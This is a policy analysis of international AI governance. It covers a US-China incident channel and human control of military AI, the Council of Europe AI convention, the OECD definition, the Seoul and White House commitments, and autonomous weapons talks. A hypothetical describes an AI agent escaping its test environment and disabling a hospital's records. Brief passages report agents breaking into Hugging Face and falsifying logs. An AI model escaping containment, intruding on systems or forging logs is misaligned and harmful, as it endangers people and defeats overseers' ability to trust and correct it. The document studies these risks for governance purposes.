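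Even Bessent's version leaves open how much a human has to do. A commander might only have to approve a whole operation, or might have to confirm each strike (Centrum.cz). Suppose an officer approves an air campaign at dawn and software then selects 400 targets over the day. The looser reading would count that as human involvement, while the stricter one would require an officer to make 400 decisions. At twenty seconds each, those decisions might involve little judgement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

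It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes a leaders' meeting without a major breakthrough and mentions no separate talks on AI. The next opportunity for talks is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* reports that the American hosts have cut the G20's sixteen working groups to four tracks and treat AI mainly as a source of innovation. Any progress on guardrails is therefore more likely in the two leaders' own meeting there than in the G20's communiqué.

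### How an incident channel would work

The channel is the most practical measure the two governments have agreed to, but its value depends on details they have not published. A hypothetical incident shows what those details would need to cover.

At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, an AI agent that an American company is testing on a copy of a hospital's network escapes the test environment. It finds a real hospital in Chengdu that uses the same software and continues its task. An hour later, doctors there cannot open patient records.

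The first requirement is a domestic duty to report, which the China specialist Paul Triolo said both countries would need. If the law gives a company two hours to report a problem and its engineers notice one at four o'clock, the company must tell the US government by six. Without such a duty, the company's lawyers might take days to decide whether to tell anyone.

An official must then decide whether the incident meets the threshold for notice. Triolo suggested to VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. By that standard, the official sends the alert at once. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. By his standard, the official has to wait, because only the Chinese know what is happening in Chengdu. A low threshold would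 produce many trivial alerts, so the governments might want a low threshold for notices between technical staff and a high one for alerting leaders. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would quickly notify leaders of any incident involving nuclear command systems.

Both ends need someone on duty who has the authority to send a message before several departments have cleared it. Arranging this may be harder than setting up the equipment. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution that combines the skill to evaluate models with national security authority and access to top leaders. An expert who understood the problem would therefore be unable to send the alert without authority, and if a diplomat without that expertise sent it, it might be no use to the hospital.

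The officer in Beijing who receives the message needs to know that it came from the US government. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs, so a more capable agent might be able to forge an email. The two governments could exchange codes by hand in advance and keep the line off the public internet.

The sender would then have to decide how much to disclose. Describing the flaw the agent is exploiting would help the hospital fastest, but it would also give China a way into every American hospital with the same software and reveal how good the company's model is at finding such flaws. A more cautious message might list the addresses the agent is working from and advise the hospital to disconnect certain machines, which would be less helpful but disclose less. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect this kind of information.

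The last requirement is a rule for what happens after an alert. Beijing might acknowledge the alert within an hour and delay any retaliation for a day while technical staff talk, and Washington might send updates until the agent has stopped. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, proposes a voluntary channel that creates no enforceable commitments, so such a pause would depend on each side's interest in avoiding a conflict over an accident.

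The same recommendations would leave clearly adversarial acts by states to other channels. That keeps the line free of accusations, but Beijing cannot know at first whether the intrusion is an accident or an attack. An attacker could also send an alert as cover. Suppose Chinese officials initially put the chance of an attack at 40 per cent, and believe that Washington would send an alert after 80 per cent of accidents and 20 per cent of attacks. An alert lowers the chance of an attack to 14 per cent (0.08 out of 0.56), while silence raises it to 73 per cent (0.32 out of 0.44).

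If American companies report so badly that an alert follows only 30 per cent of accidents, the same calculation gives 31 per cent after an alert and 43 per cent after silence. Both figures are close to the original 40, so Beijing has learned very little from the channel. The numbers are invented, but they show why domestic reporting comes first. They also show that a channel that works well creates a danger, because each side comes to expect an alert and an accident that a company conceals then looks like an attack.

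### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum that set up a direct link for emergencies. The link was a teleprinter line, not the red telephone many people imagine, and operators tested it constantly. The memorandum's annex specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the coding tapes that each embassy would deliver.

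American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in earnest during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American planes were flying to the area to investigate. An AI incident channel would likewise let one government explain an alarming event before the other drew its own conclusion. But a government whose company has lost control of an AI agent may not know what the agent will do next, whereas Johnson knew what his planes were doing.

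The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further because it regulated conduct. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range and sometimes colliding. The agreement required commanders to keep clear, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Naval attachés exchanged information about incidents, and delegations from the two navies met every year to review them, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Compliance was imperfect, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

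An equivalent rule for AI might forbid developers from testing hacking agents on machines connected to the internet. The United States and China have not agreed to such a rule. Compliance would be harder to verify than with the naval rules, because a captain can see a gun turning towards his ship, but Chinese officials cannot see how an American laboratory has set up a test.

The American and Chinese armed forces have had a maritime consultative agreement since 1998. Godek and Elmgren take it as a model in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* and conclude that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. However, China cancelled the meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter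 shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An article on China-US Focus calls an AI hotline "of questionable value" because of problems with earlier crisis communication between the two countries. The declined call supports that doubt, since a hotline is useless if one side refuses to answer when it is angry. Technical staff who exchange messages every week might be more likely to answer than a minister, which is a good reason to keep the channel in routine use.

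### A beginning, or close to the limit?

No other two countries could do better on participation, but everyone else is absent, including Australia, whose health portal an American agent breached. The agreements do badly on the other tests. Neither government has accepted a legal duty or a precise political one. There are no arrangements for checking compliance, and outsiders would find it very hard to check whether a human controlled a military decision, since an officer who approves it without thinking leaves much the same trace as one who considers it. Nobody has said what would happen if either government broke its commitments.

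It is harder to judge whether these agreements will last. The Geneva talks took place once and then lapsed. The principle of human control survived a change of American president and, according to Bessent, now extends beyond nuclear weapons, though it has become vaguer as it has spread. The new dialogue depends heavily on two men who get on well, and it will come under strain early, when the trade truce between their countries is up for renewal on 10 January.

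Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said that the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thought China was close enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up, which made talks on cooperation harder, but that dialogue could build confidence by helping each government understand the risks. Others put more weight on building confidence. Sisson said that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes that the two sides start with narrow technical problems and restore some trust before they turn to red lines (uses of AI that states agree to prohibit outright). Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, would begin with misuse by non-state groups, where neither government has to accuse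 the other.

So far the evidence favours the more pessimistic view on anything that would slow development. Three years of contact have produced no limit on either country's models, and Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. There is more reason to expect cooperation on incident warnings, because a government that reports an accident at one of its own companies reduces the risk that the other government will retaliate. Each side therefore has a selfish reason to use the channel, even if its trust in the other has not grown.

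## Do shared statements on AI turn into binding law?

Supporters of the US–China promises on AI hope that modest commitments will grow into firmer ones. Governments have issued shared statements on AI since 2019, long enough to check whether any have become law.

A law can follow a shared statement on AI without being influenced by it, because legislators may have already started work or been reacting to the same events as the diplomats. The best evidence of influence is a drafting record in which the people who wrote the law name the statement as a source. Distinctive wording from the statement that reappears in the law is nearly as good. A shared theme such as transparency is very weak evidence, since almost everyone who writes about AI favours it.

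### The Council of Europe convention

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists only one international AI instrument that is binding in form, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. The convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. WAICO's founding agreement is also a treaty, but it sets up an organisation.

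The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists seven sets of texts that the negotiators took into account, including the OECD's AI Principles, the G7's Hiroshima principles for developers and the EU's AI Act. It adds that elements of three political declarations, including the Bletchley Declaration, inspired the talks. However, a Council of Europe committee had finished a paper on the possible contents of a treaty in December 2021, almost two years before the Bletchley summit. The declaration may therefore have influenced the wording, but it cannot have started the process.

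In the case of the AI Act, which is on that list, domestic law shaped a treaty, whereas one might expect statements to become treaties and treaties to become domestic law. The European Parliament had passed the Act two months before the Council of Europe adopted the convention, and The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* finds the Act's risk-based approach in the treaty.

Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide who gets housing benefit, and the system turns down a single mother. Under the convention (Council of Europe, 2024), the state must have measures to ensure that the city documents how the system works, that the woman can get enough information to contest the decision, and that she can complain to a competent authority. The state must also have measures to assess and reduce the system's risks to human rights, and must consider whether some uses of AI call for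 a ban or moratorium. Other articles cover equality, privacy, accountability and the labelling of AI-generated content.

Most of these duties require a government to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state whose existing laws already meet them does not need to pass new ones. The explanatory report confirms that the convention creates no new human rights obligations. It also accepts guidance and other non-binding measures as means of implementation, so a government could carry out this binding treaty partly through soft law.

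How to cover private companies was the hardest question. A party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, it need only "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which. The Loop describes this choice as a way of combining American and European priorities. By October 2026 only the EU, Norway and Ukraine had declared their choice. Norway chose to apply the principles, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. The United States and the United Kingdom, which host far more important developers than Norway or Ukraine, do not have to choose until they ratify.

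The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, as long as these respect international law. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt unless testing could interfere with rights, so most training of frontier models is exempt. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the gaps for companies and national security to limit the convention's effectiveness, though he thinks its flexible, technology-neutral principles will help it last. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of the twenty jurisdictions had negotiated or signed the convention, but that doing so had not given any of them a duty aimed at general-purpose AI.

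Compliance checks are mild. Each party names an independent domestic body to oversee compliance and reports to a Conference of the Parties within two years and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it cannot punish anyone. A party can leave on about three months' notice.

By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. Fifteen of the signatory states belong to the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other five are the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. China did not take part in the negotiations.

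The convention cannot be in force in December 2026. It needs four more ratifications, three of which must come from Council of Europe members. It then takes effect on the first day of the month that follows a three-month waiting period. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 24 October, it would not take effect until 1 February 2027.

Countries are still signing slowly. Armenia became the nineteenth signatory in January 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and North Macedonia and Albania signed in May and June. Lack of time is a less convincing explanation for the missing ratifications, because Norway, Iceland and the United Kingdom signed on the first day and still have not ratified after more than two years.

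Portfolio describes an explanation by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. A government gets credit for supporting the world's first binding AI treaty as soon as it signs. Ratification would mean a fight in parliament and would help create the Conference of the Parties, which could gradually develop common expectations about how to interpret the treaty's vague duties. Governments are wary of such expectations while their competitors accept nothing similar.

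The EU risked much less by ratifying the convention because it already had a detailed AI law. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) records, five weeks before the convention opened for signature. No other party has ratified the convention, and there is little sign yet that it has changed anyone's law.

### The OECD's definition and its principles

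The OECD's definition of an AI system has spread much further than the convention. It appeared in the OECD's AI Principles of May 2019, and the US Congress used it almost unchanged in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021. The act is binding and includes the OECD's phrase "human-defined objectives", but it organises federal research and places few duties on companies.

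On 8 November 2023, the OECD revised its definition of an AI system to cover machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, for explicit or implicit objectives. The word "infer" matters most because it separates AI from ordinary software. A program that refuses housing benefit to anyone earning above a limit set by a programmer infers nothing, but a system that works out from 50,000 past cases which applicants to refuse falls within the definition.

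The explanatory report to the Council of Europe convention confirms that the drafters took their definition of an AI system from the OECD's revised text. They wanted governments to use the same terms so that different AI rules would be compatible.

The link between the OECD's definition of AI and the one in the EU's AI Act is also well documented. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, defined AI partly by a list of techniques. When the Council of the EU announced the political deal on the Act in December 2023, it said the compromise aligned the definition with the OECD's approach. The final text uses nearly the same words as the OECD's, and one of its recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose) gives international convergence as a reason. But most EU members also belong to the OECD, which revised its definition while the EU was still negotiating. The same governments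 were working on both texts, so the EU did not simply adopt a finished definition from an outside body.

The US states of Colorado, Texas and California have all passed AI laws that refer to "explicit or implicit" objectives. The phrase is unusual enough that the states are unlikely to have come up with it independently, although a legislature may have copied it from another law without looking at the OECD's text.

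Evidence that the OECD's principles became law is much weaker. They call for AI that is transparent, robust, safe and accountable, and the AI Act sets clearly similar standards for high-risk systems, covering risk management, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. But in its 2021 proposal, the Commission said it had derived those requirements from ethics guidelines that its own expert group published a month before the OECD's principles. It described the requirements only as largely consistent with international recommendations. So a non-binding document did become binding law, but it was an EU document, and the EU already had a legislature that wanted to act on it.

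Governments can also adopt a definition more easily than a principle. Using the OECD's definition saves drafters some work and helps companies that operate in several countries, but by itself it doesn't oblige anyone to do anything. Enforcing a principle such as "accountability" with fines would require a legislative majority willing to impose them.

Courts can use soft law even if no legislature has enacted it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a court can treat a company's published report under the G7's Hiroshima framework as evidence of due care. If the company's chatbot then harmed someone, the company could use the report to show that it had taken reasonable precautions, and the victim's lawyer could use it to show that the company had known about a risk. The duty of care would come from ordinary negligence law, and the shared statement would help a judge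 decide what that duty required.

### The Seoul pledge to publish safety frameworks

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen AI companies made a separate promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure severe risks, the thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable, and how they would stay below them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Similar provisions have since appeared in binding or partly binding rules in three places.

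The EU gave final approval to the AI Act on the same day the companies made their pledge. The Act already required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so the pledge cannot have produced that duty. However, the pledge could have influenced the code of practice, published in July 2025, which explains how developers can comply. The code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign it have to satisfy the regulator in some other way, and the EU can fine them if they fail.

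California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, legally requires the largest frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

| Part of the Seoul pledge | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a framework with risk thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| Publish it | A summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce risk | Yes, though companies may redact secrets |
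| Hold back a model whose risks are too high | Yes | No; the company must describe how it decides |

The EU code and California's law both closely match the pledge, but neither adopts all of it. The EU code weakens the duty to publish, and California's law omits the promise to stop.

There are also reasons to doubt that Seoul was the source. Anthropic and OpenAI published their own safety frameworks in 2023. In February 2024, three months before Seoul, a California senator introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to write safety protocols. The governor vetoed it that September. The pledge, the code and the Californian law may all come from the companies' own practice and the researchers who promoted it.

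SB 53's findings support that reading. The legislature noted that major developers had already adopted published frameworks voluntarily as good practice, but that their reports were not consistent or sufficient. This drafting record identifies voluntary practice as the origin of the rule and gives Seoul no special role. Seoul probably still helped, because it extended the practice from a handful of companies to sixteen, in North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East. That made it harder for a developer to tell Californian legislators that the requirement was unworkable. A company that already publishes a framework also has a reason to want its rivals to do the same.

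New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is mainly evidence of one state copying another. The original bill used the same term for the required document as California's vetoed SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul's agreement with the legislature brought the text closer to California's new law, SB 53, and when she signed the bill in December 2025 she said it built on that law. A third state copying New York would add little to the evidence for Seoul's influence.

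None of these laws creates obligations between governments. To the extent the pledge became law, it did so because legislatures in the EU, California and New York wanted to regulate companies within their jurisdiction. A Chinese developer that signed the pledge in Seoul but sells nothing in those places has no new duty under these laws.

### Safety institutes and a scientific report

Some statements led to new institutions instead of laws. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in the week of the Bletchley summit. At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. An international network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members included Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China.

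These bodies do technical work that a declaration can only call for. In late 2024, the British and American institutes tested a new Anthropic model and a new OpenAI model before release for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Members of the network have also tested models together in several languages, which matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language.

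The institutes are closely linked to the summits, because governments launched them at or just before the summits and cited the summits in the founding statements. But the institutes have no legal power over anyone. Developers gave the British and American institutes access by agreement and could withdraw it. Governments can also redirect an institute without asking its partners. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both continued testing models, so the change of president altered the American institute's purpose but did not close it.

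The EU's AI Office takes part in the network as a research partner, but unlike the other members, it can also demand information from developers, evaluate their models and seek fines. It has these powers under the AI Act, which is EU legislation. Another member's parliament would have to pass a similar law to give its own institute the same powers, and evidence from the institute's tests might persuade it to do so.

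The governments at Bletchley also commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*, in which around a hundred experts review the research on advanced AI. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The report makes no policy recommendations. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, named representatives to the panel advising on the 2025 edition, giving it wider backing than any frontier AI law has had.

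The report may influence law through the people who worked on it. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, also helped lead the group that drafted the risk-reduction part of the EU's code of practice. He presumably brought the same understanding of the evidence to both jobs, so the report probably influenced the code. But the code might have been the same without the report, since the other drafters knew the same research.

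### Military AI

Support for shared principles on military AI has shrunk. At the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in February 2023, around 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. About as many endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" at the Seoul summit in September 2024, but China did not. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 countries endorsed a set of principles, and neither the United States nor China did.

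None of the three texts was binding, so support cannot have fallen because they imposed new legal duties. States may have withheld support because the texts had become more specific, because the politics had changed, or because they thought any common standard might later become binding. The last explanation would mean that governments take the possibility of statements becoming law seriously enough to avoid endorsing them. The three summits had different hosts and different texts, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

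Other forums have not produced binding rules on military AI either. The Council of Europe convention and the AI Act both exclude national defence. The United States launched its own political declaration on military AI in 2023, and more than fifty countries joined it, but it creates no legal duties.

### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

Governments have come closest to negotiating rules on military AI in talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that international humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. However, there is no specific treaty on when, if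 ever, armed forces may use them.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States first discussed autonomous weapons there in 2014. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon. A group of government experts later agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be legally binding.

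Guterres wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Before the treaty's review conference in Geneva that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on new rules. On 21 November, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend the accord's legal form, and that a binding protocol remains an option.

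The outcome fell so far short because the convention's parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state objects. Suppose treaties are rated for strictness from 0 to 10, and that of the convention's 128 parties, 100 would accept anything up to 8, 25 anything up to 5, and 3 nothing above 2. The strictest treaty that could pass would be a 2, even if the 100 persuaded the 25 to accept an 8. Under a two-thirds vote, the 100 could adopt a treaty rated 8 without persuading anyone else.

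Something close to this happened in Geneva. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. A state can also use the rule to use up time. Russia's procedural objections led to several formal meetings being cancelled that week, and procedural disputes kept the conference from reviewing how well parties were carrying out the existing convention.

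A new protocol would bind only the states that ratified it, so Russia or the United States could let the others adopt a strict text and then stay out. They probably use the veto instead because a treaty with a hundred parties would affect them anyway. Allies might refuse to take part in operations that used the banned weapons, export markets would close, and over time the ban could contribute to customary law.

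Supporters of a ban can avoid the consensus rule by turning to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in its First Committee that called for negotiations on an instrument. Far fewer had demanded binding rules in Geneva, perhaps partly because an "instrument" need not be a treaty. The General Assembly could start negotiations without Russian or American consent. The resulting treaty might be strict, but it would probably lack the countries furthest ahead with these weapons. Keeping the talks in Geneva preserves a chance of including those countries, but it also lets each of them veto the result in 2028 as well.

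The dispute was also an early test of the US–China understanding on human control. The day after Bessent described that understanding on television, the United States was among the states resisting a commitment to make human control a legal duty. These positions are consistent if the US government regards the principle as its own policy, which it may interpret and change. But in that case, repeated statements by leaders are unlikely to turn the principle into law soon.

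### What became of each statement

The table counts years from the statement to the day the law took effect, or to December 2026 if none has. Drafting records support the link between statement and law for the EU's guidelines and the OECD's revised definition. The evidence is matching wording for the first OECD definition and a general resemblance for the Seoul pledge. Three years is not long for a treaty, so the absence of a law following the Bletchley declaration is weaker evidence of failure than the absence of one following the older principles on autonomous weapons. Every law that has taken effect was passed by a legislature with power over the companies or agencies concerned. None of the statements has yet limited what one government may do to another.

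| Statement | Date | Binding result | Years taken | States bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group's ethics guidelines | April 2019 | High-risk requirements in the AI Act | 5.3 to entry into force | 27 |
| OECD definition of AI, first version | May 2019 | US National AI Initiative Act | 1.6 | 1 |
| Guiding principles on autonomous weapons | November 2019 | None; possible accord by 2028 | 7 so far | 0 |
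| Council of Europe paper on a possible treaty | December 2021 | Framework Convention, not in force | 5 so far | 0 |
| Hague call to action on military AI | February 2023 | None | 4 so far | 0 |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | None; one inspiration for the Framework Convention | 3 so far | 0 |
| OECD definition of AI, revised | November 2023 | Definition in the AI Act | 0.7 | 27 |
| Seoul company pledge | May 2024 | Partly matched by California's SB 53 | 1.6 | 0; binds companies |
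| US–China statement on nuclear decisions | November 2024 | None | 2 so far | 0 |

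## Do governments and companies keep their voluntary AI promises?

Voluntary promises can change behaviour. To find out whether this is true of AI, researchers have scored companies and governments on how well they kept their promises. The scores range from 13 to 94 per cent, but much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers chose to count.

### The White House commitments of 2023

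In 2023, the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), protect model weights from theft, share information about risks, and label AI-generated images and audio.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company satisfied 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.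 The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies.

Some of these marks were easy to get. All 16 companies received a point for joining an information-sharing forum, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Fourteen got full marks for labelling images and audio, but only eight develop models that produce either, and many of the others passed because they had nothing to label. Without the four indicators on labelling, the overall average falls to about 47 per cent.

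Companies did much worse on promises that required them to share information or spend money on security. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The paper gives the average score for protecting model weights as 17 per cent in its abstract and 23 per cent in its results. The whole difference is due to Palantir, a data analysis company that is listed as scoring zero in the abstract but has full marks in the detailed scores. Either average is the lowest for any of the eight commitments.

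### The G7's high marks

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto assesses whether G7 members keep their promises. It gives each member +1 for fully keeping a promise, 0 for partly keeping it, and −1 for failing to keep it or acting against it. It then averages the scores and converts the average into a percentage, so that −1 becomes 0 per cent, 0 becomes 50 per cent and +1 becomes 100 per cent.

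In *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*, Rudolph and MacKellar (2025) graded how well each G7 member kept the leaders' promise to steer AI towards "inclusiveness and equal opportunities" in employment between June 2024 and May 2025. France got 0, and the other six countries and the EU each got +1. The average was 0.875, which is 94 per cent when the scale of −1 to +1 is converted to percentages.

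For full marks, a member needed at least four "strong actions", such as funding research on how AI will change jobs or adding AI to school lessons, but it did not have to show that work had become more equal. A member that took no strong action could still get 0 for several weak ones, such as attending meetings on AI and work. If all eight members had only attended a few such meetings, each could have got 0, which would have given the G7 a score of 50 per cent.

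The grade also covers very little of what the leaders promised. Scott reports in *G7 France* that the leaders made 33 technology commitments in 2024, more than 85 per cent of them on AI. The Toronto researchers graded 20 commitments from the 2024 summit across all subjects, and only the one about work was mainly about AI. G7 Research Group's *G7 France* reports that the leaders made 70 technology commitments in 2025, and that the six the group graded had received an average grade of 83 per cent by December.

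### Counting documents from Seoul and Hiroshima

Trackers of the Seoul pledge check whether each company has published a safety framework, which was the easiest part of the pledge to keep and to verify. The companies had promised to publish by the Paris summit in February 2025. A month after the summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a research organisation that tests AI systems, showed that ten of the original sixteen signatories (63 per cent) had done so, although xAI's framework was only a draft. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi were missing from the list. The list cannot show whether the ten followed their frameworks.

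Companies that report under the G7's Hiroshima framework, launched in February 2025, answer 39 questions on topics such as how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country and has answered every question, and that the links work. They do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD may remove an organisation from its public list for acting contrary to its report, but someone else would first have to discover that it had done so.

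Organisations are supposed to report at least once every twelve months. The OECD's list shows reports from 25 organisations in 2025, but by 30 November 2026 only 16 of them had published another. Amazon and SoftBank were among the nine that had not.

In May 2026, the OECD launched a simpler version and named about 55 organisations that had pledged to use it (OECD (2026)). Comparing those names with the list of published reports shows that about 20 of them, or 36 per cent, had a report by the end of November. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI had pledged but not published. The OECD only encouraged them to file by 1 September and may still be processing some reports, so they have not strictly broken their word. Even so, this promise was unusually clear and anyone can check whether it was kept, yet its score is far below the 94 per cent for the G7's vague promise.

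### What the scores leave out

A vague promise is easy to keep because almost any action can count. The White House commitments called for companies to protect children but did not specify how. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with two child protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. They credited any constructive step because the text gave them no way to weigh the partnerships against the encryption. The G20 Research Group had the same difficulty in its *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024), which graded leaders' promise to "work together" to unlock AI's potential, share its benefits and reduce its risks. Any joint meeting on AI arguably satisfies the first part.

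Most of these scores also measure what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. A company with excellent security might score nothing because it keeps the details secret to avoid helping thieves, while another could score well for an impressive policy that its engineers ignore. OpenAI had the highest score of the 16 companies, and in 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face. The score covered an earlier period, so the break-in does not prove it wrong, but none of the 30 indicators measured how well a company contained its agents.

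Organisations' own reports are of limited help in judging whether they keep their promises. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 Hiroshima reports, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Most did not clearly separate what an organisation already did from what it planned to do. Organisations described their safety tests but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would let a reader judge the results. This is partly because many of the framework's questions ask only whether an organisation does something. A company that tests for dangerous capabilities can truthfully answer yes whether it spends a day on each model or three months.

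A company that keeps a promise may only be doing what it would have done anyway. All 16 companies met the White House indicator on describing what their models can do, but customers want that information before they buy, so the companies might have published it without the promise. Companies may also be acting because of the law. *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* (Hersey, 2025) notes that companies' Hiroshima reports emphasize EU legislation as a source of their approach. If a company tests a model because the AI Act requires it and then reports the test to the OECD, the promise led only to the report.

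A better study would measure the same conduct before and after a promise, both in the companies that made it and in similar companies that did not. Suppose ten companies promise to let outsiders test their models before release. Four already did so, and two years later eight do, which is 80 per cent on a scorecard. But if the number also rises from three to six among ten similar companies that promised nothing, the promise probably accounts for only about one of the four additional companies. The evidence should come from auditors or incident records as well as from the companies.

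Such a study would be hard to do for frontier AI, because nearly every leading developer has signed something and few similar companies remain for comparison. The White House commitments allowed a partial comparison, since companies signed at different times. Wang and colleagues found that the seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 per cent on average, while the eight that signed that September scored 45 per cent. The second group had only two months less to comply, and the researchers suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. They had no scores from before the companies signed, so they cannot separate that explanation from an effect of signing.

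### Anthropic's promise to pause

Promises matter most when keeping them means giving something up, but scorecards rarely show what happens then. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

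Anthropic's main reason for replacing its old promise was competition. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that one company probably couldn't achieve some of the strongest protections alone. The new policy relies instead on public safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

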